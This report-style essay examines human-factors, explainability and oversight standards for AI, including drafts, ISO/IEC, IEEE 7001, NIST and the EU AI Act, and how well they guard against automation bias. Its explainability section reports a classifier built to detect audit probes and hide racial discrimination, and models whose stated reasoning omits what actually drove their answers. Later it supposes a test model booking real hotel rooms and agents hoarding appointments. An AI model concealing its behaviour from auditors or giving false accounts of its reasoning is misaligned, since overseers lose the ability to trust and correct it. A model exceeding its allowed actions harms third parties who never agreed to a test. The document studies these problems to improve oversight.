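The CEN logging draft still has some value for human factors. If a log recorded each reviewer's decision and the time it took, a deployer could see that someone had approved 400 matches at two seconds each. But the draft's example events are changes in sensor readings, system performance, security and data quality. Its contents list mentions the people involved in review only under remote biometric identification.

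DIN published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. The draft is for sale, but its contents list is free and is more promising than anything in the published AI standards. The list includes clauses on the time a person has to react, on "overload and conflict", and on cases where no human could intervene in real time. The draft sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, each of which strains attention in a different way. It also limits the risk that a provider can leave for deployers to handle. Clause 5.5, "Automation bias and human factors", has one part on awareness and another on testing.

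The same heading could cover a strict requirement or a weak one. Clause 5.5.2, "Testing for automation bias", could require a provider to plant errors and reach a stated detection rate, or only to consider whether a test would be appropriate. According to the contents list, the whole of clause 5.5 takes up less than a page, while the rules on remote biometric identification run to about two. Those rules include separate clauses on reviewers' independence and competence, which would be just as relevant to someone checking benefit refusals.

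DIN describes the scope as primarily covering organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An airport that buys the system could still give its officers four seconds to check each bag.

### Is there a gap?

*Human factors in the age of AI* (Vatn and Myklebust, May 2026) argues that the lack of human factors standards for modern AI is "a significant and unresolved standardization gap". Vatn and Myklebust, researchers at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, wrote it for safety engineers in the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Their main example is the next edition of IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard. They report that it refers more clearly to AI, through TR 5469 and TS 22440-1, and to cybersecurity, through the IEC 62443 series, but that its treatment of human factors "remains limited and largely implicit". They want the standard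 to include equally explicit normative references for human factors.

This is a reasonable demand, and functional safety engineers already do some of what it requires. In the process industry, they commonly assume that an operator will fail to respond to an alarm at least one time in ten. They count the operator as a safeguard only if the alarm is independent of whatever has failed and leaves enough time to act. Under that rule, someone who relies on the AI's own output to detect its errors would count for little or nothing as a safeguard. Without an explicit reference in IEC 61508, an engineer has to know to apply the rule to AI.

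Vatn and Myklebust's word "absence" is too strong, because standards already exist. If the ISO 9241 principles apply to every type of interactive system, as Zhao and Xu write, they apply to the checkpoint software, and a new AI standard would only repeat them. Vatn and Myklebust partly concede that standards exist, since they recommend ANSI/HFES 400 as something engineers can use now. They do not discuss IEC 62366-1, which already covers AI in medical devices, and they wrote before DIN published the draft on oversight.

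| Document | What it covers about people | Status | Coverage of human interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9241-210 | Human-centred design of interactive systems | Published 2019 | Required process |
| ISO/TR 9241-810 | Issues with robots and autonomous systems | Published 2020 | Information only |
| IEC 62366-1 | Use errors with medical devices | Published 2015, amended 2020 | Required process |
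| ANSI/HFES 400 | Readiness of a system for its users | Published 2021 | Advisory, unless a contract sets a level |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Observing and taking control of AI systems | Published 2024 | Required process at most |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight of AI systems | In development in July 2026 | Probably advisory |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight, including automation bias | Draft, August 2026 | Depends on the final clauses |

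The reply is weaker than it seems, because providers can ignore an ergonomics standard unless a law, a contract or another standard requires it. Among the published documents covered here, the firmest requirements about how people work with a system come from outside the AI committees, so a company can hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 without ever having consulted ISO 9241-210.

The content of ergonomics standards also falls short, because the testing they describe mostly checks whether people can do their task with a product that works as its designers intended. With AI, the dangerous case is a fluent, plausible output that is wrong. Zhao and Xu note that errors in conventional software are often predictable and traceable, while AI errors may appear unpredictably when the model processes new data. They conclude that standards for human-AI interaction need new design approaches, which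 hardly supports the view that the old standards are sufficient. A provider could carefully follow all four activities of ISO 9241-210, run its tests only with bags that the AI had classified correctly, and learn nothing about the 60%.

User testing is also hard to time. Vatn and Myklebust point out that it traditionally ends when the design is ready for release, but systems that providers keep retraining have no such clear endpoint. They want AI specialists, users and experts in the field of application to keep working together throughout the system's life. An update that removes the easy errors and leaves the subtle ones would make the software more accurate but could lower the share of errors that officers catch, and only a new test with people would show this.

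Skill loss is even harder to cover because it appears months after release, among the deployer's own staff. Vatn and Myklebust cite the colonoscopy study as showing that reliance on AI can reduce human performance, but the study's design can't prove this. A hospital could check for skill loss with little effort by having its doctors do some examinations without the AI and recording the results. None of the published standards in the table specifically requires this.

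## Do explainability requirements fill the gap in human factors?

If checkpoint officers miss 60% of the knives that the AI misses, an obvious remedy is to make the software show the reasons for its results, so that officers can check them. Standards committees have written whole documents about explanations, while rules on a reviewer's workload are rare. A provider could therefore argue that a system that provides explanations needs no separate rules on how people work with it.

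### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Transparency means that people get the information they need about a system, such as its purpose, training data, error rates and known limits. Interpretability means that people can follow the model itself from input to output, as they can with a credit scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. Explainability means that people can understand why the system gave a particular output. A system can be transparent without being explainable. For example, a bank can publish everything about how it built and tested its model and still be unable to tell a customer why it refused her a loan.

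The standards define explainability differently. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a specification on explainability, uses the word as an umbrella term that includes what others call interpretability but excludes transparency. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can access. A buyer therefore has to ask which definition a seller is using when it calls a product "explainable".

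TS 6254 also distinguishes a "rationale", which identifies what actually affected the system's decision, from a "justification", which is information that would be sufficient to reach that decision, whether or not it played any part. Either can count as an explanation. If a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and the bank tells the applicant that her savings are low, the bank may have given a justification without the rationale.

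### One refusal and four readers

Suppose a bank refuses any loan when its model estimates the chance of default at more than 8%. For one applicant the estimate is 11%. The software breaks this figure into contributions: 5% for the average applicant, plus 4 points for a short account history, plus 3 for high monthly outgoings, minus 1 for a steady job. The applicant has had a bank account for nine years, but she changed banks in the spring and the model has data for only the last five months.

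| Reader | What they have to decide | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the model has a fault, and where | Contributions across thousands of refusals, linked to data fields |
| Loan officer | Whether to overrule this refusal, within minutes | A sign that the case is unusual, and evidence from outside the model, such as old statements |
| Auditor | Whether the bank's refusals are lawful and consistent | Logs, error rates for different groups, and reasons that match what the model did |
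| Applicant | Whether to correct her data, reapply or appeal | Plain reasons, facts she can correct or change, and a place to appeal |

ISO/IEC make a similar point using the example of a loan applicant. An explanation for a developer should refer to the system's inner workings, because the developer can change the system. An explanation for the applicant, who can't, should focus on what she can understand and control, and it may favour comprehension over faithfulness to those workings. That is reasonable for the applicant, but the same explanation would mislead an auditor.

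The breakdown in the example is accurate, since the short history did raise the estimate. It still doesn't show the officer that the history is wrong, or show the applicant what would happen if the bank corrected the error. Subtracting the 4 points gives 7%, which is under the limit, but in a model whose factors interact, the corrected estimate could be 6% or 9%. To find out, someone has to enter the nine years and run the model again.

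### What the documents ask for

TS 6254 is the most detailed of these documents. It covers explanation methods at every stage of the life cycle and includes about two pages on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. Its stated scope is to provide descriptions and guidance, so it is advisory on the scale used here.

One aim of explainability works against oversight. ISO/IEC list "strengthening the confidence in the system" among its objectives and describe users who want reassurance that the system's decisions are appropriate. But an officer about to approve a wrong refusal needs less confidence in the system. The committee knew of this danger. A March 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) has an annex with headings on confirmation bias, over-interpretation, "excessive persuasion" and information overload, but the annex is informative, meaning it sets no requirements.

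CEN/CLC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the European adoption of ISO/IEC 12792, covers transparency. It is a taxonomy of what an organisation could disclose about a system, its models and its data. "Human factors" is one entry, on the same page as programming interfaces and configuration management. This standard, too, is advisory. Its entries are useful to consider in at least some cases, and an organisation can weigh the advantages and disadvantages of disclosing each.

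IEEE 7001 is firmer. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft they helped to write, which grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users of a robot, the levels are:

- Level 1: a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances
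- Level 2: an interactive version of the manual, such as a simulation
- Level 3: a function that answers "why did you just do that?"
- Level 4: a function that answers "what would you do if…?"

Level 5 had no definition for this group. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the final 2021 standard has five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. Anyone can read the standard for free (IEEE, 2021).

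The levels in IEEE 7001 were designed to be testable, and an assessor can test them by checking whether the required feature is there. The standard therefore reaches the fourth level of the scale for the presence of an explanation, which almost nothing else in AI standards does. But it requires nothing about the explanation's effect on its reader. A bank could pass at level 3 by installing a "why?" button, even if its officers ignored the button or believed whatever appeared. In the draft, a system also complied if it reached level 1 for a single group, so a good manual was enough.

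The content of the answer matters too. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), which proposes a rival checklist, examines the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system. The example specifies an interactive explanation and support for "why?" and "what if?" questions. It does not specify whether the explanations indicate the system's confidence or whether a doctor can ask a contrastive question, such as why the system suggested pneumonia rather than heart failure. A doctor would want both when deciding whether to overrule the system.

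NIST took a different approach in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8312, 2021). Nobles summarises the principles in *Human Factors Engineering in Explainable AI*: a system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs, the intended audience can understand them, they correctly represent the process behind the output, and the system signals when it is outside its design limits or lacks confidence. The fourth may be the most useful to a busy loan officer, because she can use the signal to decide which cases deserve her time. However, the report is voluntary and sets no measure for any of the four.

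The AI Act is binding, and Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough to "enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 86, people who believe a decision based on a high-risk system has significantly harmed them can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, but not to critical infrastructure.

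One article requires the bank to give the applicant an explanation, but "where applicable" in the other allows a provider to argue that its model has no explanation function to describe. The bank would then have to explain, on its own, a decision it may not understand.

| Document | Coverage of explanations | How close it comes to testing the reader |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Advisory | Guidance on evaluating explanations |
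| ISO/IEC 12792 | Advisory | "Human factors" as an item to disclose |
| IEEE 7001 | Required with a testable criterion | Checks that the feature exists |
| NIST IR 8312 | Advisory | Says explanations should be meaningful, with no measure |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Required process | Names the right result, with no measure |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Required process | "Clear and meaningful", for a regulator or court to judge |

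None of these explainability requirements obliges a provider to test whether the recipient understood the explanation or made a better decision because of it. Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest, because it requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and a deployer who misreads the output is not using it appropriately. The European standard that should give Article 13 more detail is still in development.

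### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Early experiments gave little reason to expect that explanations would help people use AI advice well. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had more than 1,500 online workers judge the sentiment of reviews or answer law school admission questions. An AI about as accurate as the workers gave them advice, with or without explanations. The advice improved the workers' results, but the explanations did not improve them further. The explanations also made workers more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

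Making a model easier to follow also did not help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to predict New York apartment prices with help from a model. All participants saw the model's predictions, but only some could see how it calculated them. When the model was simple, those who saw the calculation were better at predicting what the model would do but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them from the apartment's unusual features. An audit that tested only comprehension would therefore have passed this model, even though showing people how it worked left them less able to correct it.

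Professionals had similar trouble. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 US clinicians to see AI diagnoses with or without explanations, which highlighted parts of a chest X-ray. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A model with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations it still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference of about two points was small enough to be chance. The explanations should have warned clinicians about the biased model, because the highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis.

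Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, whereas earlier explanations were often a coloured image or a list of factors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

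An explanation can even improve a provider's headline figures while weakening oversight. Suppose a model makes 1,000 loan recommendations and 100 are wrong. The acceptance rates below are invented but follow the pattern Bansal and Kim found.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations the officer accepts | 765 of 900 (85%) | 855 of 900 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations the officer overrules | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
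| Right decisions in total | 805 | 880 |

The bank makes 75 more correct decisions, so the provider can truthfully advertise that explanations raise accuracy from 80.5% to 88%. But the officers now catch 25 of the model's errors instead of 40, which leaves anyone who relies on them as a safeguard worse off. The bank would have made 900 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation, 20 more than with the explanations. The fall in caught errors appears only if the provider reports results on wrong recommendations separately.

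Some explanations do help. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with AI advice. In hard mazes, where the advice was difficult to check unaided, people accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations made checking easier. They attribute this to people weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. This also fits the result on sources, since a reader can open a source and see whether it supports the answer. By this reasoning, the best explanation for the loan officer would be a line reading "account history: 5 months", next to a button that requests statements from the applicant's previous bank.

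Changing the procedure for using an AI can do more to prevent overreliance than changing its explanations. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. In their study of 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants liked them less. A provider that chooses its design by customer satisfaction would probably pick the less effective safeguard. Whether users decide first is also a human factors question, and a company could meet every explanation requirement described above without considering it.

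### Do the stated reasons match the process?

The explanations discussed so far have mostly been accurate accounts of what the model did, but many explanations are approximations. LIME and SHAP, two common methods, change the inputs many times, measure how the output changes, and estimate how much each factor contributed. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that could detect these altered inputs because they look unlike real people's data. It discriminated by race on real cases but relied on harmless factors when it detected an altered input. The explanations therefore pointed to harmless factors, and an auditor who relied on them would have cleared the classifier.

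Developers can measure some qualities of an explanation. In *MQG4AI*, Elia, Lopez and colleagues (2025) treat unfaithful explanations as a risk to manage during development, and illustrate this with a score for how faithful and stable LIME and SHAP explanations are. Such a score is useful, but it doesn't measure what readers do with the explanation.

Language models raise a harder problem, because they produce explanations in the same way as any other text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When the model was asked how it got 95, its explanation was that it had added the digits and carried the one, the method taught in school. In the terms of TS 6254, this explanation is a sound justification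 for the answer, but it is a false rationale because the model did not add the numbers that way.

"Reasoning" models write out steps before they answer, but those steps can also omit what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. If a model assessing a loan behaved the same way, a remark in the file could decide the case and be missing from the stated reasons more often than not.

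Tests with short hints may overstate the problem. METR, which evaluates AI models, repeated the test with hints too complicated to use without working through them, and reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the models nearly always showed that work. Written reasoning can therefore be good evidence when a model needs the steps to reach its answer, but a credit decision may not need them. All these figures also come from models that newer ones have replaced, so a provider would have to measure its own model again after each major update, which none of the six documents in the table requires.

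### Where the argument fails

The case for treating explanations as a safeguard runs as follows:

1. To oversee a system, people have to understand why it gives its outputs.
2. Explanations give them that understanding.
3. So a standard that requires explanations secures oversight.

The first premise is too broad. An officer who has nine years of bank statements can overrule the refusal without knowing anything about the model. The premise is more plausible when people cannot check the output independently, as with a prediction about the distant future.

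The second premise fails whenever the explanation is unfaithful or the reader stops checking because of it. It holds best for a simple model that people can follow, but in the apartment experiment people understood the model and still overlooked its large mistakes. So the conclusion doesn't follow even when both premises are true. Oversight also requires time, authority, and evidence from outside the model, which an explanation doesn't provide.

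*A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) separates tests of the explanatory information, tests of understanding, and tests of whether the explanation serves the purpose people wanted it for. This helps locate the failure, because an explanation can pass either of the first two kinds of test and fail the third. IEEE 7001's check comes before all three, since it only establishes that an explanation exists.

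There are practical reasons for stopping so early. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters sometimes found it hard to foresee why people would want transparency, and that without a purpose it was hard to decide how to measure compliance. They also warn that explanations can lead to over-confidence and may contribute to automation bias. When one general standard covers both care robots and credit models, it is much easier to test whether a system has a button than whether people make good decisions with it.

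Nobles argues that explainability needs human factors engineering because explanations have to suit people's abilities and workload. The paper also discusses Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl's warning about "explainability pitfalls", in which an explanation leads people to act against their own interests even though nobody intended to deceive them. Nobles's argument is conceptual, but the experiments support it. If an explanation works only when somebody designs it around the reader's task, an explainability requirement depends on human factors and can't replace them.

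### The best case for requiring explanations

Most of these experiments put people in the loan officer's position, with one case to decide and little time. The argument for explanations is much stronger for developers, auditors and appeal handlers, who work differently.

Debugging is the clearest example. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned from pneumonia data that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have caused deaths. With a model whose workings doctors could read, Caruana's team could find the pattern and remove it. Testing on similar data would not have revealed the problem, because the prediction was accurate.

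Auditors benefit from comparing many explanations. One refusal for "short account history" reveals little, but if that reason appears in 40% of refusals for recent immigrants and 8% of refusals for everyone else, the auditor has a difference to investigate. Explanations that are slightly wrong in individual cases can still show such a pattern, provided that nobody has designed the model to hide it.

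Courts have begun to settle what an explanation must contain when someone wants to appeal a decision. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that EU data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that showing how far different personal data would have changed the result could be sufficient. The words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation must give the real reasons for the decision, so a convenient justification might fail. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a right to an explanation, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

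The refused applicant would benefit from such a rule. She would read "account history: 5 months", know at once that it was wrong, and send her old statements. She has the outside evidence that the loan officer lacked, a strong motive to use it, and as much time as she needs.

Appeals can still help only the people who make them. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals, and the bank reverses 80% of those refusals, it corrects 8 of every 100 wrong refusals. Someone has to notice other kinds of error at the time, because nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received, and a patient whom a sepsis model wrongly scores as low-risk may never know there was a score to question.

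## What changes when the system is a general-purpose model?

A credit model or a sepsis detector performs one task, and its provider can state where it will be used and on whom. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can summarise documents, write software and operate other programs. Companies build these models into products the developer has never seen. Most AI risk standards begin with the system's intended purpose, so the developer of a general-purpose model has no obvious place to start.

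*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers used to train a separate model for each problem, so managing the risks of the model and managing the risks of its use were in effect the same task. Now one model has many uses, and a flaw that is serious in one can be trivial in another. The paper contrasts summarising a film review for personal use with summarising a legal contract.

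Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 2% of its summaries. Someone who uses it to choose among 100 films gets two misleading summaries and may waste two evenings. A law firm that gives it 5,000 contracts gets 100 faulty summaries, and if its lawyers catch 60 of them, 40 go to clients. The developer reports the same 2% error rate for both uses because it tests only the model.

Piorkowski and colleagues propose assessing the risks of the model separately from those of its use and context. The law firm could then use the developer's 2% figure and work out for itself what happens to a faulty summary. In practice, buyers often have little information beyond the developer's documentation and public benchmark results.

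### Company frameworks and risk standards

The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models have written their own rules, called frontier safety frameworks. A framework typically lists a few catastrophic risks and sets capability thresholds for each, which are levels of ability at which the company has to take further precautions. These frameworks are not standards in the sense used here, because each company writes its own and can change it without anyone else's consent.

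*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related safety standards. The table summarises the main differences.

| Part of the process | Company frameworks | Risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks | Mostly a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | A procedure for finding risks, with no list |
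| Deciding how much is acceptable | Capability thresholds, mostly described in words | Criteria based on likelihood and consequences, which the organisation has to define |
| Analysing the risk | Mainly tests of the model, sometimes with early signs that trigger deeper tests | Several techniques together, including a check on existing safeguards |
| Acting on the result | Specific safeguards and decisions, such as stopping development | General options, a written plan and a review of the remaining risk |
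| Assigning responsibility | Named officers or committees, often with no commitment on resources | Top management, with separate oversight and adequate resources |

The frameworks are more useful to an engineer who has to make practical decisions. Meta's framework ties its risk thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. Several frameworks also include serious incident reporting or outside testing, which general risk standards rarely cover.

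The standards are better at making an organisation justify its decisions. US aviation rules allow fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. But AI company thresholds mostly describe a catastrophe to avoid, without specifying its likelihood or severity. If a framework has a level 4 for both weapons and automated AI research, a reader can't tell whether the two represent equal risk.

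Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend that future standards for frontier AI connect thresholds to severity and likelihood, and define the scope and context of each assessment. These recommendations belong together, as a ransomware example with invented figures shows. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on small firms, 2% succeed, and each success costs €200,000, so the expected loss is €4 million. A new model that anyone can use helps them write better emails and malware. Attempts rise to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%:

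1,500 × 0.03 × €200,000 = €9 million

If the developer gives the same model only to 200 vetted security companies, the criminals may gain nothing, and the loss stays near €4 million. The model's score on a test of hacking ability is the same in both cases, so a threshold based on the score alone would treat the two releases alike.

Many of the inputs to such a calculation would be guesses, and a precise total can hide that. But the company would at least have to write down its assumptions about who will use the model, and others could then dispute those assumptions.

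Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the recommendation on context is harder to follow for a model with no single application. They suggest that the developer start with its own use of the model, where it knows the setting. For other uses, the developer can get information through contracts with customers and by monitoring after release.

Some companies avoid setting an absolute limit by assessing "marginal" risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline. This test can be weak when the baseline is the previous model. If each new model may carry 10% more risk than the one before, seven releases can nearly double the risk (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) even though each one passes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists this gradual increase among the dangers of shifting baselines.

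### Testing the model without its users

*Open Problems* also reports that companies' frameworks for identifying risks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They give less systematic attention to the tools the model can reach, how customers configure it and where they deploy it. The paper adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

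Responsibility is also unclear. A company that builds a CV-sorting tool on another company's model knows the recruiters but may know little about the model, while the model's developer may know little about the recruiters. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standardised way to list what such a product depends on, or who is responsible where its components connect.

They sort their open problems by cause. They class the neglect of deployment settings and human interaction as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it. But researchers have not reached a consensus on how to predict real-world effects from capability tests. A standards committee could therefore require developers to consider the deployment setting now, but it would struggle to specify a test that predicts those effects.

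Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already measured the imbalance in testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They collected safety evaluations of generative AI and sorted them into three layers. For false information, a capability test measures how often the model produces false statements, a human interaction test examines whether people believe them in a particular application, and a systemic impact test looks for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the news.

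Weidinger and colleagues (Google DeepMind, 2023) report that 85.6% of the evaluations they found tested capability, 9.1% tested human interaction and 5.3% tested systemic impact. They argue that capability tests are necessary but can't establish whether a system is safe, because harm also depends on who uses the system and for what purpose.

The percentages need some care because the review covered only evaluations that its authors and reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023, and it counted a large study with many users the same as a small automated test. Companies may also have run user tests that they never published. Still, later work found a similar pattern. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, concluded that most evaluations centre on the model. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) adds that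 most test single responses, and that the few tests of longer conversations usually involve someone trying to break the system. Such a test would not show whether a lonely teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot over six months. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still found that most assessments focused on isolated models and that, apart from basic attempts to provoke bad behaviour, few involved a representative number of people.

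Cost is one reason. It heavily influences which assessments people choose, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University told a workshop in June 2024, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025). Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that people usually measure what is easy to measure. Weidinger suggested looking for cheaper substitutes for expensive methods so that evaluators could compare the results of several tests. For the law firm, a cheap substitute might be to have 20 lawyers each check 30 summaries with planted mistakes. This would measure how well the lawyers catch mistakes, which the developer's 2% figure leaves out, though it would provide no evidence about hospitals.

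### What the European Code and the NIST profile require

In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under the Act, developers can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists, though only the standard would give them a presumption of conformity. The main international standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, are not a substitute. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe them as primarily about narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

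The Code's transparency chapter is for all developers of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that these developers fill in a standard form that includes the model's use cases, and that companies building on the model can ask to see the form. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission notes that the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

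That chapter addresses context more thoroughly than the company frameworks do. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which requires companies that sign it to:

- estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk
- test the model with tools and surrounding software that match its expected use
- describe how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it
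- explain its uncertainties and assumptions about that use
- update the report to the authorities if changes in use seriously undermine the case that the risks are acceptable

The first item addresses one of Ziosi and colleagues' main criticisms of the frameworks. However, companies still define their own risk tiers. They must define them in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates.

The chapter also lists possible sources of risk, including the degree of human oversight, the number of users, the vulnerability of the environment and interactions with other AI systems. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, emphasises that companies have to look at sources beyond the model's capabilities. A company therefore has to consider whether people oversee the model, but the chapter includes no test of whether those people notice its mistakes.

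Most of the chapter uses "context" to mean the model's technical surroundings. A developer would have to find out that a customer has connected the model to a database of contracts, but would be less likely to ask how many summaries each lawyer checks in an hour. Part of the reason is that the chapter covers systemic risks, and a faulty contract summary would not normally count as one. The four risks the chapter names are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

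On this report's scale, the safety chapter rates as a required process for both the setting and users, for companies that sign it. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents are testable. They match those in the draft of EN 18286, but the chapter adds a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1, July 2024) applies the agency's AI Risk Management Framework to generative systems. One of its risk categories, "human-AI configuration", includes automation bias, over-reliance and emotional attachment to a system. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the profile highlights human behaviour as a source of risk, including when someone repurposes a system unsafely. The profile also covers independent assessment and monitoring after release.

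The profile covers ordinary problems between people and AI, such as a lawyer who stops reading the original contract, better than the European safety chapter does. But it is voluntary guidance, so a company could use it to plan a good user study or ignore this category of problem altogether.

### Use before release

Standards usually treat the operating context as beginning with a customer. But before the first customer uses a model, its developer may have been using it for months to write code, run experiments and test other models. During that time, one company is the provider, the deployer and the users' employer, so it could describe the setting precisely. Ziosi and colleagues (2025) note that internal use can itself create severe risks.

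The AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Code goes further for its signatories. It counts the developer's own use of a model as "use", and the company's report on a model must describe how it is used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. However, the company only has to complete the full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. Until then, it can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, so employees could give a new model considerable access before the full assessment is done. A safety framework on the website of METR (2025) has a separate section for reports on the risks of internal use, and it would be sensible for a standard to require one too.

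Such use can affect people outside the company. Suppose a developer tests a model on a copy of a hotel booking site. The copy breaks down, and the model books 30 rooms on the real site instead. The hotel's staff and the guests who then can't get a room are affected persons, and they never agreed to take part in a test.

A company could also miss such actions for a long time. If a model does something unintended on a real website in 1 of every 1,000 test runs, 10,000 runs produce about 10 cases. A reviewer who reads a random 2% of the logs has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing none of them. A written description of the test setting could require an automatic alert whenever a model sends information to an outside website. This would be more reliable than asking the reviewer to read more logs.

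The developer could also cut off live internet access during tests. This would follow the order of priority in ISO/IEC Guide 51, because it removes the hazard instead of relying on someone to notice it. But it would make the tests less realistic, since many customers will let the model browse the internet, and the Code requires signatories to match the tools available in expected use. A copy of some websites on a closed network may be a good compromise, but a model might behave differently if it can tell that the sites are copies. A standard could require the developer to record such differences between the test and real use, as the Code's definition of a valid evaluation suggests.

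### Several agents in one setting

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a payment system. Agents increasingly work together or compete for the same things, so even a realistic test of one agent may not show what a group will do.

Adding agents can make checking less reliable if each agent relies on the others' checks. Suppose one agent catches 90% of faulty invoices. Three such agents working independently would together miss only 1 in 1,000. But if relying on each other lowers each agent's catch rate to 40%, together they would miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The company would then pay more than twice as many faulty invoices as with one careful agent.

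Making one agent responsible for the final check might prevent this. A standard could require companies to assign responsibility clearly, whichever models they use, but each company would still need to test whether the assignment works.

Agents that serve different people can cause another problem. If a clinic has 60 appointments for 50 patients, and each patient's booking agent reserves three as a precaution, the first 20 patients take every appointment, leaving none for the other 30. Each of those 20 agents has done what its user wanted and would pass if tested alone.

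Both examples are invented, but they show why "the system" can be the wrong unit to test. The clinic has to set a booking limit because no agent's provider can see the whole queue.

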